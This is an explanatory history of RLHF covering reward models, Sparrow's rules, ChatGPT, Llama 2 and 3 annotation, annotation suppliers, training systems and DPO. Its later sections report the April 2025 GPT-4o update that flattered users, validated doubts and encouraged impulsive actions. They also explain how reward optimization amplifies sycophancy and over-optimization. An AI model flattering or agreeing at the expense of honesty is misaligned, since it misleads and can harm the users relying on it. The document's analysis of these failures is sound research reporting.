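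Bai and colleagues relied on less careful labeling than OpenAI did. They let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices. About 20 workers produced some 80 percent of the early data. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time, yet the largest reward model's rankings matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did. This is possible because a model trained on many judgments can average out individual mistakes.

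However, the reward model can't average out mistakes that most judges share. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses, even when the links didn't work. The reward model also scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know".

#### Weekly updates

The weekly updates were a form of online data collection, though not the continuous kind used for Atari. After each round, Bai and colleagues trained a new reward model and a new policy on the old and new comparisons together.

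To check that any benefit didn't come only from more data, they trained two assistants on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the starting model's replies, and the other used an equal mix from the three sources in the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This tested updating more fairly than the earlier studies of text had, but it doesn't show how much the weekly RLHF models added, because the mix also included the best-of-16 replies.

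As the replies improved, they became harder to compare. The final reward model predicted people's choices with 74 percent accuracy for the starting model's replies, but only 67 percent for the RLHF models' replies.

#### Reward and distance

Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

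$$\text{gain in reward} \;\approx\; c\,\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $c$ is a constant. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence.

They explained this by looking at small changes. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and one of them scores a point higher. Raising that answer's share from 50 to 60 percent increases the average score by 0.1, with a divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70 percent increases the score by 0.2, with a divergence of 0.082, about four times as large. The gain is proportional to the change in share, while the divergence grows with the square of that change. Other small changes follow the same pattern, as long as the starting model was not already optimized for the reward.

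The straight line doesn't rule out over-optimization. To check for it, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, using the first to train the policy and the second to evaluate it. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. This check can miss errors that both reward models share.

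They also conjectured that, as long as the line stays straight, RLHF may only be making the model more likely to use skills it already had, instead of teaching it new ones.

Reinforcement learning also didn't seem to harm Anthropic's larger models. The smallest did worse on standard tests afterward, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters usually did better, even without pretraining data mixed into the training. OpenAI had different results, and the choice of tests explains only part of the difference. Scores on HellaSwag, for example, improved at Anthropic, but plain PPO lowered InstructGPT's score on the same test.

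### Sparrow's rules

In September 2022, DeepMind presented an assistant called Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow in ordinary language, covering matters such as threats, insults, medical advice and pretending to be human, instead of asking people which of two replies was less harmful. That question doesn't define harm, and the answer doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected reply.

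Some participants received one of these rules, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. A rule model was trained on these judgments to read a conversation and the text of a rule and estimate whether the reply broke that rule. A second reward model was trained on ordinary comparisons of replies. Reinforcement learning used both models, so Sparrow could not score well by being only agreeable or only cautious.

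For factual questions, Sparrow could write a search query. A program sent the query to Google and added the results to the conversation, and Sparrow used them as evidence for its answer. The evidence supported the answer 78 percent of the time. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time.

Separate judgments make it easier to see which part of the standard a model fails to meet, and they let developers change one rule without redefining "harmless". But they only cover what someone has thought to write down. The paper also found that a model can follow every rule in each conversation and still be biased across many conversations, for example by answering questions about some groups less accurately than questions about others.

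### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. Its announcement said the company had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. To train the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

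In the announcement, OpenAI also blamed some of the model's faults on this training. It said ChatGPT was often too wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more complete, and because of over-optimization. It added that example answers can teach a model to make things up, because the right answer depends on the model's knowledge but trainers write examples from their own.

More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It is hard to say how much RLHF contributed to this, because several things changed for the public at once.

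Much of ChatGPT's ability came from its base model, part of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They already wrote fluent text and code, so the base model alone can't explain the sudden attention.

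The feedback step made that ability easier to use. The best evidence is InstructGPT, where the same kind of training made a model follow instructions, mention fewer things that weren't in the text, and work without a carefully written prompt. ChatGPT's data extended this to conversations, where a user can ask a follow-up question or point out a mistake. OpenAI published no dataset sizes or comparisons with other models in its announcement, so nobody outside the company could measure the effect of these changes.

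ChatGPT's interface put the model in front of people who had never used a language model. Two days before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had given developers access to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model also trained with PPO on human feedback, but it attracted far less attention. This suggests that RLHF and a strong base model were not enough for mass popularity, and that a free chat page made a large difference.

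Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta put Galactica, a language model for science, on a free website without training it on human preferences. Meta took it down three days later, after researchers complained that it wrote convincing falsehoods. This suggests that a public web page was not enough for a model to succeed either, but does not prove it, because Galactica had a different purpose and ChatGPT also wrote convincing falsehoods.

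### Whether reinforcement learning mattered

Developers disagreed about which stages of this training were necessary. Bai and colleagues considered only the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning essential, and the only supervised fine-tuning they used was context distillation. Others came to think good example answers could be enough.

In 73 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the final 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the version trained only on example answers. The later training stages therefore improved the model, but they also gave it different data. Labelers wrote 89 percent of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, while all the prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers, as did those in the test. Labelers also spent additional time ranking answers for the later stages. A supervised model trained on more answers to customers' prompts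 might have closed some of the gap.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of learning from comparisons. *WebGPT* did, and selecting the best answer with a reward model beat PPO. For most of 2022, OpenAI also sold a model, text-davinci-002, that used human judgments without a reinforcement learning algorithm. According to the company's index of its models, it learned from labelers' example answers and from model answers that labelers had given the top rating.

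*LIMA* (2023) went further and used no preference data. Its researchers trained LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter language model, on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People judged the trained model's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. It also did better than a version of LLaMA trained on 52 times as many examples, which suggests that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The paper argues that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

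This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a capable assistant. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 differed in both base model and training. Claude and GPT-4, both trained with RLHF, generally did better than LIMA, but their base models also differed, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

LIMA was also less reliable when a wrong answer could do harm. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implied. The thousand good answers it was trained on included few examples of what to avoid.

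Bai's conjecture that RLHF concentrates a model on things it can already do fits the view of pretraining in LIMA. Reinforcement learning may still be necessary, because a model that can refuse a dangerous request may do so only some of the time, and developers may need many judgments of the model's answers to make it refuse consistently. Meta, where much of the LIMA team worked, used more than a million human comparisons for its next model, Llama 2, two months later.

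Experiments with the same base model are a fairer test. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford found that PPO raised a small LLaMA model's win rate against text-davinci-003 about ten percentage points above what supervised fine-tuning achieved. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF also handled prompts unlike those in training better than supervised fine-tuning did, and that its advantage grew as the prompts became less familiar. However, the RLHF models gave much less varied answers.

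## Annotators, suppliers and training systems, 2023 to 2026

A company that sells an assistant has to keep training new versions, while a research team can stop after publishing its results on one. The company needs people to judge each version, suppliers to recruit those people, and software that can run several large models at once. Most companies publish little about this work. The fullest public account in 2023 was *Llama 2*, Meta's paper on the language model of that name and its chat version.

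### Weekly batches at Meta

Meta started with supervised fine-tuning. It set aside millions of example answers from other collections and paid suppliers for fewer, better ones, stopping at 27,540. Researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the trained model's and found the model's were often about as good. Meta therefore moved more of its annotation effort to comparisons. It collected 1,418,091 of them, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries.

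Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how much better the chosen one was. The answers came from two different versions of the model, which made them more varied. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines. For safety, annotators tried to provoke bad answers and also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47 percent of these comparisons, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18 percent. Both were unsafe in the other 35 percent, which the preferences alone would not have shown. Meta excluded cases where annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

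Meta collected the comparisons weekly because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Suppose early answers are often too short, so the reward model learns to score longer ones higher. Once the policy always writes long answers, length no longer separates good from bad, and the reward model has little basis for ranking them. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training. It also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models.

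#### Two reward models

Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so Meta trained a reward model for each. Their accuracy depended heavily on how different the two answers were:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model, on helpfulness data | Safety model, on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
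| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the models did little better than chance. People also agreed less often on those pairs, so some of the errors may reflect differences of opinion.

Meta used the strength ratings in training too, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l-m)}}$$

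Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $m$ is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between them. If the scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when $m$ is 0 and 0.69 when $m$ is 1, so a larger margin makes training push the scores further apart. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mostly on pairs with a clear winner.

During reinforcement learning, the two scores had to become one reward. Meta marked some prompts in advance as likely to lead to unsafe answers. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the rule was

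$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt was marked, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

High helpfulness therefore couldn't make up for a very low safety score. In Meta's tests, 89 percent of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers. Marking risky prompts meant that the safety score also counted in some of the cases the threshold would have missed.

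#### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions with human feedback, using only rejection sampling up to the fourth. As in *WebGPT*, the model generated several answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best, but Meta then used the chosen answers for supervised fine-tuning. Because this sampling happened during training, the model needed to generate only one answer when responding to users. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, which Meta also used to train the smaller models.

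The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from the version just before it, and some skills had weakened. The paper reports that adding the best samples from all earlier versions largely fixed this, but it gives no figures.

After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. Each PPO step on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2 in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF. At one stage a week, collecting the judgments would take about three months, far longer than the final reinforcement learning run.

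In human evaluations on about 4,000 prompts, the largest model beat ChatGPT 36 percent of the time, tied 31.5 percent and lost about 32.5 percent. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate was above 60 percent. The human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts. Three people judged each comparison, and their agreement was only moderate, between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lowest for models of similar quality, where it mattered most. These results show that a published method could produce a model competitive with ChatGPT on ordinary requests. They don't show how much the weekly batches contributed, since the data, the base model and the training methods all differed.

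### What Llama 3 changed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described six rounds of a similar process. Meta kept the reward model and rejection sampling, now choosing among 10 to 30 answers for each prompt. It replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Meta tried both and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and worked better, especially on tests of whether a model follows exact instructions. It also removed the margin from the reward model's loss because its benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew.

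After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could now edit it or tell the model how to improve it. Either method produced a third answer that ranked above the other two. Editing helps when even the preferred answer is poor.

Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, because they came from models closest to the one being trained. For both, it used only pairs where the annotator had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". Dropping the close pairs removes much of the noise and disagreement, but also the annotators' judgments about finer differences in quality.

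By this time, a model had written most of the training examples. People supplied the prompts and rankings, and the reward model chose among the generated answers. Meta generated more than 2.7 million programming examples and used tests to check many of the solutions. Human annotations made up 2.4 percent of the multilingual data for supervised fine-tuning.

With so much generated text, Meta needed different quality checks. Early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so it used rules to remove examples or balance their number. It looked for good examples using both the reward model's scores and ratings from a version of Llama 3. The two often differed, and Meta kept an example if either was high, because this found more of the good examples in its tests. This makes sense if each method misses different good examples, but it also keeps bad examples that only one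 method overrates.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data with an account of how it was collected. He adds that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. The largest recent public collections of preference data are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Estimates of how much human judgment current assistants use therefore have to rely on partial accounts and on what suppliers earn.

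### Buying judgments

According to Lambert, a developer buying this data first has to find a supplier with capacity, and new customers may have to wait because suppliers favor large budgets and well-known names. The two sides then agree on long instructions that set priorities and cover unusual cases. For mathematics and programming, the developer has to book annotators weeks in advance.

In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer uses the first batches mostly for calibration, looking for misunderstandings, revising the instructions and throwing much of the data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should visibly improve the model. If the developer's training software isn't ready by then, the annotators keep judging answers from an outdated model, and the data may be useless before anyone trains on it.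 He thinks companies have probably wasted millions of dollars this way.

Lambert says some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Standard contract terms often bar buyers from releasing the data or other products made with it, which is one reason so little of the data is public.

While building Llama 2, Meta found that examples from different platforms and suppliers led to markedly different model results, so it advised checking data even from paid professionals. For Llama 3, it added a formal quality review, gave annotators regular feedback, and made the prompts harder as the model improved.

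Annotators usually record their preferences on a scale. A five-point scale allows a tie, while a scale with an even number of points forces a choice. Developers often reduce these answers to "A is better" or "B is better" before training, which discards the difference between a strong preference and a guess. Whatever the scale, annotators tend to favor longer answers and certain kinds of formatting, and the opening words of an answer can influence them too much. Lambert considers the biases toward length and formatting easier to detect and correct than the bias toward flattery, because people like flattery and few instructions rule it out.

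### From crowdwork to experts

In 2021, Askell and colleagues suspected that contractors couldn't tell the team's two largest models apart. As models improved, developers needed annotators who could find a mistake in a legal argument or a long program, and the business of supplying annotators changed to meet that need.

Scale AI, founded in 2016, first labeled images for self-driving cars and later supplied judgments for language models. Surge AI, founded in 2020, specialized in language. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge earned more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting service and now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge and improve models' answers.

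In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. The deal gave Scale's other customers a reason to leave, because a developer's instructions and prompts can reveal what it is working on. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

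The latest figures come from companies and the press. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* gives a revenue figure that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had posted online. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese article by 茄子 (July 2026), cites The Information's report on a Mercor financial document. Inc. Russia cites TechCrunch's figures for two competitors.

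| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, up from $1 billion four months earlier | Chief executive's claim |
| Mercor | $614 million from January to June | Press report on a financial document |
| Handshake | More than $1 billion a year | Press report |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year, up from $100 million eight months earlier | Press report from an unnamed source |

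The yearly figures are run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. Mercor's $2 billion run rate equals about $167 million a month, but the company averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of 2026. Rapid revenue growth could explain the difference.

They are also gross figures, counted before the companies pay annotators. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or more than $4 million a day according to Outlook Business. Micro1 keeps $150 million to $200 million of its $500 million after paying its annotators. The gross figure is more useful for estimating how much developers spend on human work, though an investor might prefer the net figure.

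None of these figures measures spending on RLHF alone. The same companies also sell example answers, test questions and simulated software in which models practice tasks. In July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, which designs these environments. Rising revenue is good evidence that developers still pay for human expertise, but it only weakly suggests that they are buying more comparisons.

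Mercor depends on few customers, and developers of large models accounted for about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor called the breach's effect on customers' and contractors' data "very limited". The company also hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats Mercor's claim that more than five million experts have joined its network, but that figure doesn't show how many have paid work at a given time.

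### What the Kenyan workers did

The best-known report on working conditions, published by *Time* magazine in January 2023, concerns a different job. OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company with employees in Kenya, to read passages of text and label each by category, such as sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in detail.

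OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that recognizes toxic text. Such a filter can block a chat assistant's output or remove passages from training data. The Sama work contributed to the safety of ChatGPT, but it was not RLHF, because the workers did not choose between an assistant's answers. The preference comparisons for InstructGPT came from contractors OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI.

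*Time* reported that workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts called for it to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Four workers told the magazine that the material had mentally scarred them, and those who attended the counseling sessions found them unhelpful. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months earlier than planned.

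Comparison work can involve similar material, because someone has to write prompts that provoke unsafe answers and then read the results. In January 2025, workers sued Scale AI in California, alleging that writing and judging prompts about violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically and that the company had given them too little support. Another lawsuit, from December 2024, accused Scale of misclassifying workers as independent contractors and underpaying them. Surge AI faced a similar suit in May 2025. These are allegations, not findings by a court. Classification matters because California employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, and most contractors are not.

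The Kenyan lawsuits against Meta and Sama are about another kind of work again. There the plaintiffs had moderated posts on Facebook.

### Running four models at once

RLHF requires a training system as well as human judgments. Training with PPO usually needs four large models: the policy, the reward model, the value function, and a fixed copy of the original model (the reference model) for the KL penalty. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides each training step into three stages. The policy generates answers, the other three models process them, and the program then updates the policy and the value function.

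Memory is the first difficulty. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, and a typical GPU of this period held 80. The two models in training need much more, because the program also stores the values used to adjust each weight. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for each of these models. If all four models have 70 billion parameters, they need about 2,520 gigabytes in total, or 32 GPUs, not counting the memory needed to process the text.

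The second difficulty is speed. A model can process all the words of a finished answer at once, but it has to generate them one at a time. For each new word, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle during the fetch. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured training on a 7-billion-parameter model in *OpenRLHF* and found that generating the answers took about 80 percent of the time.

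Software built for ordinary training can make text generation much slower. To save memory, Meta had spread Llama 2's weights over many GPUs, which then had to exchange them constantly. This worked well for updating the model but made generating text about 20 times slower. Meta solved this by assembling the weights on each machine before generation began and freeing the memory afterward.

#### Separate machines

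OpenRLHF is free software that puts the four models on different GPUs. It uses vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, to write the answers, then copies the updated weights to it after each round of training. DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier system, kept all four models on the same GPUs, which left little memory for writing many answers at once. OpenRLHF's developers tuned DeepSpeed-Chat as well as they could and timed both on 1,024 prompts:

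| Model size and number of GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 16 GPUs | 855 seconds | 471 seconds | 1.8 times |
| 13 billion, 32 GPUs | 1,529 seconds | 609 seconds | 2.5 times |
| 34 billion, 32 GPUs | 3,635 seconds | 1,526 seconds | 2.4 times |
| 70 billion, 32 GPUs | 10,407 seconds | 4,489 seconds | 2.3 times |

Writing answers faster accounts for about 85 percent of the time saved on the smallest model, where updates became slower, but only about a fifth on the largest. For the largest model, most of the remaining savings came from faster updates and from reading and scoring the answers more quickly, because the system had to divide and move the weights less.

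#### One set of weights, divided two ways

Training the policy and generating text with it on separate machines adds a delay to each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the training GPUs must send 140 gigabytes of new weights to the generation GPUs at every step. Sheng and colleagues report that this transfer can take more than a third of the step. Some GPUs also sit idle while others work.

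Keeping the policy on one set of GPUs avoids the long transfer, but training and generating answers need different arrangements of the model. Eight GPUs might train a 7-billion-parameter model fastest if each holds an eighth of it. They may generate answers faster with four copies of the model, each split across two GPUs, so that each pair can work on different answers. HybridFlow switches between the two arrangements without storing extra copies of the weights. This cut switching time by up to 89 percent compared with OpenRLHF.

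HybridFlow also calculates where to place each model. With 16 to 64 GPUs, placing all four models on the same machines, as DeepSpeed-Chat does, was fastest. With 128 GPUs and 13-billion-parameter models, separating them, as OpenRLHF does, was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the value function and 16 for each of the other two models.

Sheng and colleagues report that HybridFlow processed between 1.53 and 20.57 times as much text per second as the older systems. The highest figure largely reflects a weakness in Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, which didn't save its intermediate results for earlier words and had to recompute them for every new one. For PPO, HybridFlow was on average 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF. These are still large gains, though HybridFlow's developers ran the tests themselves.

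The public version of HybridFlow is called verl. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it with OpenRLHF and a newer system, slime, among the widely used tools for this kind of training. Because the code is free, a university group no longer has to write its own system to train a language model with PPO, though it still needs GPUs and preference judgments.

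#### Waiting for the longest answer

By 2026, many models wrote long chains of reasoning before they answered, which made the stage of training in which the model writes answers harder to manage. *ReFlow* (2026), citing earlier work, puts this stage at around 80 percent of training time, and *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 80 percent. Answers also vary widely in length. In *DORA*'s data from the Chinese company Meituan, one answer in a hundred was more than ten times as long as the median. If the program waits for every answer before it updates the policy, most of its processors sit idle until the last few answers are finished.

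Asynchronous training avoids waiting for the longest answers by starting an update once enough answers are ready. The long ones continue, but the policy has changed by the time they finish. DORA lets the old version of the policy finish each answer it started, and limits how many versions behind the current policy that version may be. A low limit keeps the data fresh but brings back some of the waiting.

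On public benchmarks, DORA made the writing stage up to 8.2 times faster but training overall only up to 2.12 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because writing is only part of each step. If it takes half the time, even instant writing could only double the overall speed. In production, Meituan used thousands of processors to train a model with about 500 billion parameters and reports that writing was up to 6.2 times faster. DeepSeek made a similar change and, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Much of this work trains models on mathematics and code, where automatic checks can supply the reward. Engineers built the early systems for human preferences, but the same infrastructure works with any reward.

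### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company had finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the problem.

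OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This behavior is called sycophancy, which means pleasing users by agreeing with them at the expense of honesty or good advice.

#### The added signal

OpenAI trained its models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

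As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of main reward and thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Neither reward has changed, but the flattering answer now wins.

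OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had access to the evidence. But it described its assessment as early, and its post contains no experiment that removes only the thumbs reward from the update. That reward's exact contribution to the problem is therefore uncertain.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required before release measured it either, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and released the update.

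The trial was a poor safeguard for a reason that the robot hand of 2017 had already illustrated. It measured, among other things, how often people clicked thumbs up, and the update had trained the model to earn those clicks. If a user enjoyed being told that a bad plan was brilliant, both the trial and the new reward counted the answer as a success. The trial was therefore unlikely to detect excessive flattery, though it could have detected a model that people disliked.

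The timing of the feedback was also a problem. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum. A click records how someone feels right after reading an answer, so it can't show whether the advice turned out well a month later.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release even when a model's measured results are good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It also said it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to discourage flattery.

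Most of these measures concern how people decide to release a model. That is appropriate, since the testers had noticed something and the company overruled them. But the measures depend on someone recognizing the next unwanted behavior, since a test for sycophancy will not detect other faults that nobody has identified yet.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit

The problem became visible in the thumbs data, but paid annotators can also teach a model to flatter users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

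A slight preference is enough, because optimization magnifies it. Suppose annotators choose the agreeable answer over an equally good frank one 55 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a difference in score of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

$$e^{0.20/\beta}$$

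With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would now give the agreeable one 88 percent of the time. If annotators preferred it 60 percent of the time, the figure would be 98 percent. Training turns a small majority into a much larger one even when the reward model has measured the annotators' preference correctly.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analyze this mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and show that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with a user's stated belief when answers that endorse the belief get a higher average reward than answers that don't. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This requires a reliable way to recognize unwarranted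 agreement, which is easy to spot when a user makes a false claim but much harder when she asks whether to leave her job.

Another possible remedy is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers, since that person has less reason to enjoy the flattery. Lambert raises this as a question inspired by John Schulman, who led the development of PPO. But a second judge is impractical in a long conversation, because someone must choose immediately after every answer for it to continue. Thumbs-up data has no second judge, because the ratings always come from the user who received the answer.

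## What replaced parts of the method, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2022, training an assistant usually involved annotators, a reward model and PPO. Researchers have since found ways to do without each of these. A group at Stanford University removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Anthropic and Google replaced many of the annotators' judgments with a language model's. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using a reward model for questions whose answers a program can check.

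### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective with a KL penalty. Written out in full, its best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, solve this formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective becomes

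$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same.

Researchers had known this result for years, but they couldn't use it to write down the best language model. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up over every possible answer. DPO avoids the problem by using the formula in reverse. Solved for the reward, it gives

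$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

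where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and use the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This is the same calculation as fitting a reward model, except that it adjusts the policy's own parameters. The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function has an equivalent of this form, which predicts the same choices and leads to the same best policy.

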